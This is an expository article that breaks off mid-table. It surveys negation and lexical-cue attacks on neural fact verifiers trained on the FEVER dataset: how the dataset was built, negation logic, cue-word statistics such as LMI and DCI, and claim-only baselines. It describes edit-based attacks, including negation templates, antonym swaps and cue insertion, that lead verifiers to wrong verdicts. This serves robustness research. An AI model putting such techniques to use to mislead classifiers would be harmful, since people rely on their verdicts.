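# Negation and lexical-cue attacks on neural fact verification models

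## Fact verification, the FEVER dataset, and when a changed word should change the verdict

Fact verification is a natural language processing task in which a model, called the verifier, judges whether evidence supports a written claim, refutes it or does not settle it. This judgement is the verdict. Since 2018 a large share of the research on this task has used FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of claims about people, films, places and other subjects of Wikipedia articles. Neural networks trained on FEVER soon scored well on its test claims, but researchers then found that a small edit to a claim, sometimes a single word, could lead the same networks to the wrong verdict.

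Many of these edits involve negation. Suppose a verifier outputs "supported" for both "Bullitt is a film directed by Peter Yates" and "Bullitt is not a film directed by Peter Yates". One of these verdicts must be wrong, but the error alone does not show why. The model may never have learned how "not" changes the meaning of a sentence. It may rely on lexical cues, which are words or phrases that appeared with one verdict more often than chance in the training claims, and make little use of the evidence. The test itself may also be at fault, if whoever edited the claim gave it the wrong label. To choose between these explanations, we need to know how the data was created and what the correct verdict is after each kind of edit.

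### The task and the usual pipeline

In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) defined the version of the task that most later work adopted. A system receives only a claim. It must find relevant sentences in Wikipedia and then assign one of three verdicts: SUPPORTS, REFUTES or NOT ENOUGH INFO. The verdict describes how the claim relates to the evidence. Thorne and colleagues deliberately avoided the labels "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is only one source among many.

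A typical example comes from *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims* (Thorne, 2022), a doctoral thesis by the dataset's first author. The claim is "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". The evidence is a sentence from the film's Wikipedia page that names Peter Yates as director and D'Antoni as producer, so the verdict is REFUTES.

The last step closely resembles natural language inference (NLI), an older task in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In FEVER, the evidence serves as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, so researchers could adapt NLI models with few changes. For SNLI, a large NLI dataset, annotators wrote hypotheses that were definitely true, definitely false or possibly true given the premise. FEVER's annotators instead had to ask whether the chosen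 sentences gave them strong reason to believe the claim, or stronger reason to disbelieve it. Thorne describes this as a relaxation from strict to plausible entailment. The difference matters for negation because a reasonable reader's interpretation of a negated sentence can differ from its strictly logical meaning.

Most systems split the work into three stages. The first searches Wikipedia for pages relevant to the claim, the second selects a few sentences from those pages, and the third, the verifier, outputs a verdict based on the claim and those sentences. The baseline that Thorne and colleagues published with the dataset ranked both pages and sentences by TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives more weight to rarer words, and kept five of each.

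Because the claim is also the search query, editing it can make the search fail before the verifier runs. "FEVER: a Large-scale Dataset for Fact Extraction and VERification" examines 961 of the baseline's errors on unedited claims. In 58% of them, the search found no correct evidence. In only about 14%, the verifier had suitable evidence but still chose the wrong verdict. Many later experiments therefore skip the search and supply gold evidence, the sentences that human annotators selected. A wrong verdict then comes from either the verifier or an incorrect label in the dataset.

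### How annotators built the dataset

FEVER contains 185,445 claims. A team of fifty annotators, all native speakers of US English, produced it in two separate stages.

In the writing stage an annotator saw one sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote claims from it, each stating a single fact about the subject of the page. To keep the claims from being mere paraphrases, the annotator could also draw on a "dictionary", which gave the opening sentence of every page that the source sentence linked to. The same annotator then altered the claims in six ways, which the dataset's makers call mutations. Their guidelines illustrate all six on the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK":

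- rephrasing: "President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom";
- negation: "Obama has never been to the UK before";
- substitution of something similar: "Barack Obama visited France";
- substitution of something dissimilar, such as attendance at the White House Correspondents' Dinner;
- a more specific claim, such as a state visit to London;
- a more general claim, such as a visit to a country in the EU.

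By Thorne's count, negation produced 14.0% of the claims, and each of the other five mutations produced between 13.4% and 13.7%. The remaining 18.1% were unaltered. Annotators found it hard to write inventive negations, and the team redesigned the interface to discourage them from simply inserting "not".

Annotators in the labelling stage knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence. They searched that page, and others if they wished, for sentences that supported or refuted the claim. They recorded those sentences as evidence and chose NOT ENOUGH INFO when they found none. Because the label depended on this search and not on the type of mutation, a negated claim could receive any of the three verdicts, depending on what was negated and what Wikipedia contained.

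Five annotators independently labelled a sample of 7,506 FEVER claims. Their agreement, a Fleiss kappa of 0.68 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was close to the 0.7 reported for SNLI. When the dataset's makers rechecked 227 examples, they judged 91.2% fully correct and found the wrong label on only four. Most of the other faults were incomplete evidence. This much label noise cannot explain a twenty-point drop after an edit, but it does limit the accuracy one should expect.

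The guidelines also define refutation more strictly than a casual reader might. Annotators had to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" NOT ENOUGH INFO when the evidence described her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. Likewise, evidence that someone was an actor does not refute the claim that the same person was a lawyer. Evidence of a different birthplace does refute a claim about birthplace, because a person has only one.

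### Splits and scoring

The verdicts are unevenly spread in the training data:

| Split | SUPPORTS | REFUTES | NOT ENOUGH INFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80,035 | 29,775 | 35,639 |
| Development, in the dataset paper | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Test, in the dataset paper | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Reserved for the 2018 competition | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 |

About 55% of the training claims are labeled SUPPORTS and only 20% are labeled REFUTES, so a verifier that always answered SUPPORTS would be right on more than half of them. It would be right on exactly a third of the development claims, because the dataset's creators balanced that split by discarding examples from the larger classes. They also kept all claims written from the same Wikipedia page in a single split, so that a model could not benefit at test time from having trained on other claims from that page.

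FEVER results come in two currencies. Label accuracy is the share of claims with the right verdict. The FEVER score is harsher, because for SUPPORTS and REFUTES it also demands the right evidence. Let y be the correct verdict and ŷ the predicted one, let Ê be the set of sentences that the system returned (at most five count), and let E₁, …, Eₖ be the alternative sets of evidence that annotators recorded, each sufficient by itself. The system earns a point when

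ŷ = y, and either y = NOT ENOUGH INFO or Ê ⊇ Eᵢ for at least one i.

The FEVER score is the share of claims that earn a point. Extra evidence sentences do not lower it. On the original test set, the baseline reached 50.91% accuracy, but only 31.87% when correct evidence was also required. In *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) reported the results of an open competition between 23 teams on the reserved claims. The winning system had an accuracy of 68.21% and a FEVER score of 64.21%. By 2022, Thorne's own pipeline, with newer components, had reached 74.80% and 69.13%.

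A program that answers NOT ENOUGH INFO to every claim gets a FEVER score of 33.33%, higher than the published baseline, because that verdict needs no evidence. When an edit lowers a system's FEVER score, the loss may come from the evidence search, the verifier or both. Label accuracy with gold evidence better isolates the edit's effect on the verifier.

### The verifiers

Five verifier designs recur in the studies of edited claims. Decomposable attention, the verifier in the 2018 baseline, matches each word of the claim with related words in the evidence and classifies the matched pairs. In its basic form, it does not track word order. ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) passes both texts through a recurrent network, which processes words in sequence and so represents each word in its context, and then aligns and compares the texts. The Neural Semantic Matching Network (NSMN) is a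 modified ESIM described in *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018). Nie, Chen and Bansal used this design for page search, sentence selection and verdict, and won the 2018 competition with it. BERT is a transformer, a network built from layers of attention without recurrence. Its developers trained it on large amounts of general text before others fine-tuned it for particular tasks. RoBERTa keeps BERT's architecture, but its initial training was longer and better tuned.

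Thorne trained four of the five under the same conditions. The accuracies below are for the development set.

| Verifier | Accuracy with gold evidence (%) | Accuracy with retrieved evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 63.76 | 50.93 |
| ESIM | 81.31 | 67.57 |
| BERT | 87.51 | 75.59 |
| RoBERTa | 88.54 | 77.22 |

Claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO have no annotated ("gold") evidence, so a researcher has to supply some. Thorne tried random Wikipedia sentences and sentences from pages that the search had returned, and the figures above use the second method. The verifier recognised 99% of the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims when given random sentences, presumably because evidence on an unrelated subject is easy to spot, but only 79% when given retrieved ones. Anyone comparing accuracies across papers therefore has to check which method each paper used, though studies that report only SUPPORTS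 and REFUTES avoid the problem.

Even on unedited claims, the verifiers mistook refuted claims for supported ones more often than the reverse. In Thorne's breakdown for retrieved sentences, they labeled 11% of refuted claims SUPPORTS and about 4% of supported claims REFUTES. This may be partly because the training data had more SUPPORTS examples. A verifier can therefore fail on an edited claim simply because the edit changed the correct verdict to one it predicts less accurately.

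### Denials and opposites

To say what an edit should do to the verdict, it helps to simplify a little. Let U be the set of all possible situations, C the situations in which the claim is true, and W the situations that the evidence leaves open. Then:

- SUPPORTS means that W lies wholly inside C;
- REFUTES means that W and C do not overlap;
- NOT ENOUGH INFO means that W lies partly inside C and partly outside it.

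A plain denial, "it is not the case that …", is true exactly when the original claim is false. Logicians call such a pair contradictories. Evidence that supports a claim therefore refutes its denial, and vice versa, so this kind of negation swaps SUPPORTS and REFUTES. NOT ENOUGH INFO stays the same, because evidence that leaves open whether the claim is true also leaves open whether its denial is true.

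Most antonyms behave differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) distinguishes contradictories from contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates isn't wise" are contradictories. "Happy" and "unhappy" are contraries, because nobody can be both but plenty of people are neither. Black and white are also contraries, as are good and bad. Both kinds of opposition obey the law of non-contradiction (both cannot be true), but only contradictories also obey the law of excluded middle (at least one must be true). The encyclopedia's entry on contradiction discusses both laws.

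Let D be the situations in which a contrary of the claim is true. D does not overlap C, and together they don't cover all of U. If the evidence supports the claim, W lies inside C and therefore outside D, so the contrary is refuted, just as the denial would be. If the evidence refutes the claim, the contrary may be supported, refuted or left unsettled, because W may lie inside D, outside it, or across its border. If the evidence does not settle the claim, it may refute the contrary but cannot support it, because a contrary entails the denial. A researcher who swaps a word for its opposite in a supported claim therefore knows that the new claim is refuted, but has to check the evidence again if the original claim was refuted.

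Some FEVER researchers have built this distinction into the verifier itself. *ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) describes a system that aligns each phrase of the claim with a phrase of the evidence and labels each pair with a logical relation. A small automaton then uses the sequence of relations to move between the three verdicts. *QA-NatVer* (2023) describes a later system with the same last step. Earlier work in NLI had grouped contradictories and contraries together, but Krishna and colleagues separated them. For the claim that a work is a short story, they label "is not a short story" as negation and "is a novel" as "alternation", their term for a contrary.

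The verdict on the invented claim "Marta Lind won the 1998 election" depends on the evidence. Evidence that Lind won with 54% of the vote supports the claim, and evidence that Lind did not stand refutes it. Evidence that Lind was one of four candidates, without the result, is not enough to decide either way.

| Edit | Edited claim | Old verdict SUPPORTS (Lind won) | Old verdict REFUTES (Lind did not stand) | Old verdict NOT ENOUGH INFO (Lind was a candidate) |
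|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory negation | Lind did not win the 1998 election | REFUTES | SUPPORTS | NOT ENOUGH INFO |
| Antonym | Lind lost the 1998 election | REFUTES | REFUTES | NOT ENOUGH INFO |
| Broader negation | Lind has never won an election | REFUTES | NOT ENOUGH INFO | NOT ENOUGH INFO |
| Implicit negation | Lind failed to win the 1998 election | REFUTES | disputable | NOT ENOUGH INFO |
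| Double negation | It is not true that Lind did not win the 1998 election | SUPPORTS | REFUTES | NOT ENOUGH INFO |
| Neutral insertion | Lind definitely won the 1998 election | SUPPORTS | REFUTES | NOT ENOUGH INFO |

In the first column, every genuine negation, broad or narrow, gives REFUTES. The second column is more complicated. Someone who did not stand neither won nor lost, so "won" and "lost" are both refuted. If the evidence had been that Lind came second, "won" would still be refuted, but "lost" would be supported.

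### Where negation stops being simple

The broader negation in the table illustrates scope, the part of a sentence that a negation applies to. "Was not born in Paris" denies only the birthplace, while "was never born" denies the birth itself. For someone born in Rome, both the original claim "was born in Paris" and its negation "was never born" are refuted. This issue arises in FEVER research because *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) lists "was never born" among its templates for negating claims automatically. The rules in Thorne's thesis restrict the template to supported claims, whose negated versions can safely be labelled REFUTES.

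"Barack Obama toured the UK" and "Obama has never been to the UK before" are contraries, although FEVER's guidelines classify the second as a negation of the first. They cannot both be true, but both would be false if Obama's only visit had been to change planes at Heathrow.

Thorne excluded claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO from the negating edits, reasoning that they would need fresh annotation. This is overcautious for a strict denial, whose verdict should still be NOT ENOUGH INFO, but it is justified when an edit changes "was born in Paris" to "was never born". An annotator who cannot discover where the person was born will label the original claim NOT ENOUGH INFO, but almost any biography refutes the edited one.

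Another rule in the thesis produces incorrect labels. It changes "an American" to "a Canadian" in supported claims and classes the edit as a simple negation, so the new verdict is REFUTES. But a person can be both American and Canadian, so evidence that an actor is American does not refute the claim that the actor is Canadian. By the reasoning that FEVER's guidelines apply to Shakira, the verdict should be NOT ENOUGH INFO, and a verifier that gave this answer would be marked wrong.

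Scope can also be ambiguous in a single sentence. "All of the band's albums did not reach the top ten" may mean that none did or that not all did. If the evidence is that three of the five albums did, it refutes the first reading and supports the second. English speakers use both readings, and grammar doesn't determine which one an annotator had in mind.

Expressions such as "failed to", "lacks", "denied" and "without" also negate, but an edit that searches for a short list of negation words will miss them. They often carry extra meaning. "Failed to win" suggests an attempt, which is why the table marks the verdict as disputable for a person who never stood. One reader will say that Lind did not win, and another will object that nobody can fail at something they did not try. The adverb "mistakenly" is harder still. Krishna and colleagues give the claim that the song "Hot Right Now" is mistakenly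 attributed to DJ Fresh, alongside evidence that it is by DJ Fresh. The correct verdict is REFUTES. Their system output SUPPORTS, and deleting "mistakenly" changed neither its chain of logical relations nor its verdict.

Double negation cancels in logic and in English sentences like the one in the table, but elsewhere in English it may not. According to the Negation entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, denying a contrary does not restore the original. A person can be not unhappy without being happy, and something "not uncommon" is less than common. In some varieties of English, "ain't never done nothing" expresses a single negation with three negative words. Krishna and colleagues report a related failure with "neither … nor". Given the claim that the series *Psych* is neither a drama nor a comedy, and evidence that it is a comedy-drama, their system marked a negation for each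 of the two words, but its automaton wrongly cancelled them against each other and ended at SUPPORTS.

Presupposition is a subtler exception to the swap. If the evidence shows that a film had no sequel, the claim "The sequel to the film was directed by a woman" seems refuted. Its negation, "The sequel was not directed by a woman", seems refuted too, because it also assumes there was a sequel. Philosophers since Frege and Russell have disagreed over whether such sentences are false or neither true nor false, and a dataset with three verdicts has no separate label for them.

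Readers also tend to take a plain denial as asserting the opposite. "I don't like him" literally leaves room for indifference, but most people hear dislike. Evidence of lukewarm reviews literally supports the claim "Critics did not like the film", but an annotator who follows ordinary usage might well label it REFUTES. None of this matters much for most FEVER claims, which concern dates, jobs, places and film credits, and where "is not" has the effect the simplified picture predicts. It does matter when thousands of claims are edited automatically and nobody reads the results.

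### Three ways to attack a verifier

The studies in the following sections use three kinds of edit, and a wrong verdict means something different for each.

Correctly adding or removing a negation changes a claim's verdict from SUPPORTS to REFUTES, or the reverse. If researchers negate a set of claims, half of them supported and half refuted, a verifier that judged the original claims correctly but is unaffected by "not" will get every new verdict wrong. A verifier that outputs REFUTES for every claim containing "not" will get half of them right, all on claims that were originally supported, without using the evidence. It would get a perfect score on a test that negated only supported claims. To detect this behavior, researchers need negated claims whose correct verdict is SUPPORTS, such as "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni".

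Replacing a word in a supported claim with its antonym also changes the label. The swap adds no "not", so a verifier can't rely on explicit negation words and must know how the two words relate in meaning. When the original claim was refuted, the correct label after the swap varies, so a study that simply reverses the label will score some correct verdicts as errors.

Inserting a cue word should leave the correct verdict unchanged. The researcher adds a word such as "definitely", or a phrase containing a negative word, without changing the claim's meaning. If the model's verdict changes, the insertion caused it. This makes insertion the most direct test of reliance on lexical cues, provided the added words are neutral. Even short words often change a claim's meaning. For example, Nie and colleagues reprint the FEVER claim "Giada at Home was only available on DVD", which the evidence refutes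 because the programme aired on a cable television channel. Without "only", the same evidence no longer settles the claim.

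## Which words in FEVER claims predict the verdict: evidence from counting

The usual way to find cue words to insert into a claim is to count how often each word or phrase appears under each verdict in the training data, without looking at the evidence. Researchers had already found such cues in NLI datasets when Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, counted those in FEVER. They reported bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words) because they found these easier to interpret.

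### Local mutual information

The obvious statistic is p(l|w), the share of a phrase w's occurrences that fall in claims with verdict l, but rare phrases reach extreme values by chance. A phrase that occurs only once has a share of 1 for its claim's verdict. Schulte, Binau and Derczynski (2020), in *Maintaining Quality in FEVER Annotation*, examined 14,320 words and bigrams from FEVER's training claims and found that 12,126 appeared with only one verdict. None of these appeared in more than 1% of the claims. Ranking by p(l|w) would put thousands of them at the top.

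Schuster and colleagues therefore ranked phrases by local mutual information (LMI), which also takes frequency into account:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l|w) / p(l) )

Here p(w, l) is the number of times the phrase appears in claims with verdict l, divided by the number of occurrences of all phrases in the dataset, and p(l) is the verdict's overall share. The logarithm is zero if the phrase is as common under the verdict as chance would predict, and it grows as the phrase becomes more exclusive to that verdict. Multiplying by p(w, l) ranks rare phrases lower.

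Two phrases show how this works. About 20.5% of the training claims are refuted. For "did not", p(l|w) is 0.83, or 4.05 times that share, and the natural logarithm of 4.05 is 1.40. For "yet to", p(l|w) is 0.90, the ratio is 4.40 and the logarithm is 1.48. "Yet to" is the purer cue, but it is also much rarer. The published LMI scores imply that, in every million bigrams, "did not" occurs about 1,056 times in refuted claims and "yet to" about 487 times:

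- "did not": 0.001056 × 1.40 ≈ 0.001478
- "yet to": 0.000487 × 1.48 ≈ 0.000721

(These frequencies assume natural logarithms. Another base would change both by the same factor.) The greater purity of "yet to" raises its score by 6%, and its rarity lowers it by 54%, so its score is about half as high. A phrase that occurred once in a million bigrams, in a refuted claim, would be perfectly pure but score only 0.0000016.

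### The leading phrases

The table gives all ten top REFUTES phrases that Schuster and colleagues published, and the first few for the other two verdicts. The last two columns give p(l|w) in the training data and the development set, respectively.

| Verdict | Phrase | LMI (millionths), training | Share, training | Share, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUTES | did not | 1,478 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
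| REFUTES | yet to | 721 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| REFUTES | does not | 680 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| REFUTES | refused to | 638 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| REFUTES | failed to | 613 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| REFUTES | only ever | 526 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| REFUTES | incapable being | 511 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| REFUTES | to be | 438 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| REFUTES | unable to | 369 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| REFUTES | not have | 352 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| SUPPORTS | united states | 271 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
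| SUPPORTS | least one | 269 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| SUPPORTS | at least | 256 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| SUPPORTS | person who | 162 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| SUPPORTS | stars actor | 143 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | worked with | 221 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | s name | 99 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | award winning | 98 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | wyatt earp | 96 | 0.42 | no occurrences |

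Nearly all the REFUTES phrases deny or restrict something. The exception, "to be", is probably often part of "yet to be". Schuster and colleagues appear to have dropped some short words before pairing the rest, which would turn "incapable of being" into "incapable being".

The SUPPORTS scores are much lower, partly because of how LMI is calculated. "Least one" predicts its verdict as reliably as "yet to" (0.90 each) and is slightly more frequent within its own verdict. It scores 269, compared with 721 for "yet to", because 55% of the training claims are supported, and 0.90 is only 1.6 times that share. LMI is good for ranking phrases within one verdict, but comparing scores across verdicts makes the cues for the most common verdict look weaker than they are.

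Eight of the ten REFUTES phrases predict the verdict better in the development set than in training, while all the SUPPORTS phrases in the table predict it worse. Unlike the training set, the development set has equal numbers of each verdict, which raises the REFUTES shares and lowers the SUPPORTS shares even if annotators used the phrases in the same way. If we reweight the training counts to make the three verdicts equally common, the share for "least one" falls from 0.90 to between 0.77 and 0.80, depending on the verdicts of the other claims containing the phrase. The observed development share is 0.77. The share for "at least" should fall to about 0.5, and it falls to 0.48. "Person who" falls to 0.61, which is further than the balance explains. On the whole, the SUPPORTS cues recur about as reliably as one could expect, although Schuster and colleagues concluded that they carry over less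 well than the REFUTES cues.

The NOT ENOUGH INFO list is less coherent. Three of its ten phrases are the names Wyatt Earp, Will Ferrell and Tim Rice, and none of the three occurs in the development set. FEVER keeps claims from the same Wikipedia page in one split, so a cue tied to a person's page is unlikely to recur in another split.

Schuster and colleagues also correlated the training and development values of p(l|w) across the top-ranked bigrams. For REFUTES and SUPPORTS, the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.8 for the first 50 to 100 bigrams and dropped at around rank 400. It was less stable for NOT ENOUGH INFO. The leading cues a model learned in training would therefore also help it on the development claims, so a good development score could not show whether the model relied on them.

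### How many claims contain a cue

A list of phrases does not show how much of the dataset they affect. Schuster and colleagues estimated this by taking the 1,000 training bigrams with the highest LMI for each verdict and searching for them in the development set, which in their version had 6,666 claims per verdict. They gave three percentages for REFUTES: 57.6%, 59.5% and 34.3%. Their wording makes the first a share of the refuted claims, but they then write that only 59.5% of those claims have the verdict REFUTES, which cannot be right. The numbers fit together if they mean the following:

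- Claims of any verdict that contain at least one of the 1,000 REFUTES bigrams number about 3,840. This is 57.6% of 6,666, and about 19% of the whole development set.
- Of those 3,840 claims, 59.5%, or about 2,285, are refuted.
- Those 2,285 claims are 34.3% of all 6,666 refuted claims.

About a third of the refuted claims contain a phrase from the list, compared with 32.8% of supported claims and 16.2% of NOT ENOUGH INFO claims.

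Schuster and colleagues call these claims "potentially biased". The qualifier is needed because the list of 1,000 bigrams includes many weak cues, and some refuted claims would contain one by chance. If the bigrams had no connection with the verdict, a third of the 3,840 claims, or 1,280, would still be refuted. The actual number is about 1,000 higher, and this excess is 15% of all refuted claims. But the search misses any cue that is not a bigram on the list.

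### Where the phrases came from

The negative phrases most likely come from the writing stage, when annotators altered claims that were originally supported. Negating a supported claim usually produces a refuted one, so negative words became concentrated in claims labeled REFUTES. Very few annotators would have had reason to write a negative sentence that Wikipedia supported.

Thorne and colleagues, who created FEVER, anticipated part of this problem. They gave annotators many examples of each kind of alteration, redesigned the interface to show all six kinds at once, and made it highlight any altered claim that contained "not".

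The highlight may have pushed annotators towards other negative phrases. Only three of the ten leading REFUTES bigrams contain "not". "Yet to", "refused to", "failed to", "incapable of being" and "unable to" all deny something without triggering the highlight. "Incapable of being" is such an odd way to write "is not" that it suggests annotators were avoiding the simpler word. They could also have avoided "not" by adding "only", which often makes a true sentence about someone's career false, as in "is only a singer".

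This explanation remains an inference. Thorne and colleagues did not publish counts from before and after the change, and some annotators might have written "failed to" anyway, for variety. Their guidelines also gave "has never been" as an example of negation, which shows annotators a negative phrase without "not". The redesign did not remove the cue, since "did not" still has the highest LMI of all in the counts.

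The SUPPORTS phrases probably also come from an instruction to annotators, but a different one, which was to make some claims more general. A more general version of a supported claim is still supported, and generalizing produces phrases like "appeared in at least one film" and "is a person who acts". This would explain why such bland words predict a verdict, but no study has traced the phrases to the instruction.

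### Productivity, utility and DCI

Schulte and colleagues used the same training claims and reached the milder conclusion that FEVER is "somewhat free of superficial artefacts". They adapted three measures from Niven and Kao's work on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), in which a system chooses between two possible assumptions behind an argument. Coverage is the share of all claims that contain a word. Productivity is the share of those claims that have the word's most common verdict. Utility is productivity minus the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 1/3 for three equally common verdicts and 1/2 for ARCT's two options.

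Because SUPPORTS claims would otherwise outnumber the rest, Schulte and colleagues discarded claims at random until the three verdicts were equally common, and repeated this ten times. In the balanced data, "not" had a productivity of 0.86 and "only" 0.90, each with a coverage of 0.04. No other word with similar coverage had a productivity close to these. But both words ranked below some ordinary function words on the harmonic mean of utility and coverage. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

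| Word | Utility | Coverage | Harmonic mean | Utility × coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| an | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| and | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| is | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.013 |
| not | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.021 |
| only | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.022 |

The product has a more direct meaning than the harmonic mean. It is the accuracy a program gains over random guessing if it outputs a word's most common verdict whenever that word appears and guesses at random otherwise. By this measure, "not" and "only" rank highest, at about two percentage points each.

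Two points is small compared with ARCT, where the same calculation gives seven points for "not". The word had a productivity of only 0.61 there but appeared in 64% of the examples. This supports Schulte and colleagues' view that no single word is as damaging in FEVER as "not" was in ARCT.

Their figures for single words also understate the importance of negative phrases as a group. They found it hard to explain why 53% of the claims with "to", a seemingly neutral word, were refuted. A possible explanation is that five of the ten REFUTES bigrams in the LMI list contain "to", among them "failed to" and "refused to". Counting words one at a time splits a single writing habit among "not", "only", "to", "incapable" and others, so each looks minor. Coverage is also a share of all claims, which understates how common these words are among refuted claims. If "not" appears in 4% of a balanced sample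 and 86% of those claims are refuted, then about 10% of all refuted claims contain "not". For "only" the figure is about 11%.

Schulte and colleagues introduced a measure of their own as well, dataset-weighted cue information (DCI). It compares two verdicts at a time. Let H be the entropy of a word's distribution over the two verdicts, which is 1 when the word is equally common under both and 0 when it appears under only one. Let f be the share of claims containing the word. Then:

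DCI = √( (1 − H) · f^(1/3) )

The cube root keeps very common words from dominating the scores. A word in 4% of claims scores 0 if it is equally common under both verdicts and about 0.58 if it appears under only one. The highest score in FEVER was 0.583, for "only" in separating SUPPORTS from REFUTES. "Not" came next, with 0.568 for separating REFUTES from NOT ENOUGH INFO and 0.495 for separating SUPPORTS from REFUTES, where "incapable" scored 0.456. The best word for separating SUPPORTS from NOT ENOUGH INFO was "person", at 0.449.

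DCI also covers skip-grams, which are short sequences of words with gaps of up to two words. With these gaps, counts can skip the names that fill most FEVER claims and capture the wording around them. The top entries included "is … not" and "only … a". Schulte and colleagues acknowledged that the DCI ranking agreed with the phrases that Schuster and colleagues had found. The two groups therefore largely agree on which words are cues, and differ more on how serious a problem a cue is when it appears in a small share of claims.

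### Czech claims and other datasets

If the cues come from how annotators wrote the claims, translation should preserve them and a different way of writing should change them. *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022) describes two Czech datasets: CsFEVER, a machine translation of FEVER with about 127,000 claims, and CTKFacts, with 3,097 claims that journalism students wrote from the archive of a Czech news agency. Using the same balanced sampling as Schulte and colleagues, the paper reports that "není" ("is not") and "pouze" ("only") remained strong cues in CsFEVER.

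Their productivity was 0.57 and 0.55 respectively, well above the 1/3 expected from guessing but below the 0.86 and 0.90 for "not" and "only" in English. Both words were among the top 20 cues by the harmonic mean of productivity and coverage, but neither was common enough to reach the top five. The paper concludes that they have a limited effect on the dataset as a whole.

CsFEVER is not independent evidence about annotators, because it reuses FEVER's claims. CTKFacts is a better test because students wrote its claims in another language, using news reports, although they too altered an initial claim. The paper describes the results as similar, which suggests that the habit is not peculiar to FEVER's fifty annotators.

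Refuted claims produced in other ways contain different cue words. *FaVIQ* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2021) built 188,000 claims from questions that people had typed into Google. Many of the questions were ambiguous. Someone who asks when a film was made may mean the year of filming or the year of release, and swapping the two answers gives a false claim that a person might believe, without adding any negation. Park and colleagues calculated LMI for these claims and for FEVER. The top REFUTES bigrams in FEVER were "is only", "only a", "incapable of", "is not", "was only" and "is incapable". Their list probably differs from that of Schuster and colleagues because they kept the short words. The top phrases in FaVIQ, such as "of the", "on september" and "released in", included no obvious negation and had much lower scores.

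The scores were also lower than in FM2, whose claims came from players of a game, and in a dataset of yes/no questions that researchers had rewritten as claims. For SciFact, a set of about a thousand scientific claims, the comparison covered only the dataset's size and the length of its claims.

Park and colleagues then read 30 refuted claims each from FEVER and FaVIQ. Nine of the FEVER claims used explicit negation, such as "Southpaw hasn't been released yet", and four used an antonym, such as a claim that a baseball team "lost" a championship it had won. For 18 of the 30 FaVIQ claims, the verdict depended on telling apart closely related people, events or properties. With so few claims, the true share of negation among FEVER's refuted claims could be from about 15% to 50%. That range includes the 34.3% from the bigram search, although the two methods count different things.

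It seems possible to limit these cues without dropping negation. *FEVEROUS* (2021) describes a later dataset whose evidence includes tables as well as sentences, and whose claim alterations still include negation. Associations between words and verdicts were monitored throughout annotation using normalized pointwise mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated items and 1 for items that always occur together. The paper reports no strong association between any claim words and a verdict. One type of claim was associated with REFUTES, at 0.23, which the paper attributes mainly to negation and entity substitution. The monitoring may have helped, but the dataset also differs from FEVER in other ways, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of monitoring.

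### An available cue and a used cue

These counts involve no verifier, so they show that a model could improve its accuracy by treating "did not" as a sign of REFUTES, but not whether any model does. A verifier that understood negation perfectly and checked every claim against the evidence would also output REFUTES for 90% of the development claims with "did not", because that is the correct label for 90% of them.

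The two kinds of verifier differ on the exceptions, which are rare in FEVER. According to Schulte and colleagues' figures, about 4% of claims contain "not", and 14% of these are not refuted. If the test set resembles their sample, roughly 56 of its 9,999 claims are exceptions. A verifier that output REFUTES for every claim containing "not" would lose about half a percentage point on them, too little to notice in an overall score.

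Showing whether a model relies on cue words takes an experiment on the model. When Niven and Kao removed the information that cue words provided in ARCT, BERT's accuracy fell from 77% to 50%, which is chance. The counts alone could not have predicted such a large drop, since they showed that "not" could add only about seven points to accuracy.

Counts can also miss cues. Together, "not" and "only" would raise a guesser's accuracy by about four points, but when Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on the claims without any evidence, it reached 61.7% on the development set, 28 points above chance. A neural network can combine many weak signals that no list of bigrams would include, or use facts about the world that it learned before training on FEVER.

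## Classifiers that see only the claim

To measure how well verdicts can be predicted from claims alone, researchers train a classifier on claims and their verdicts, without the evidence, and test it on new claims, also without evidence. Such a model outputs the same verdict for a claim whatever the evidence contains. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was correct until the tennis player Simona Halep won the title in July 2019. Once Halep's Wikipedia page recorded the win, a verifier that used the page should have switched from SUPPORTS to REFUTES, which a claim-only classifier could not do.

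Its accuracy needs two comparisons, one with chance and one with a verifier that receives both claim and evidence. Schuster and colleagues made both on FEVER's development set, after tuning their classifiers on a held-out fifth of the training data:

| Model | Input | Accuracy on three verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | none | 33.3 |
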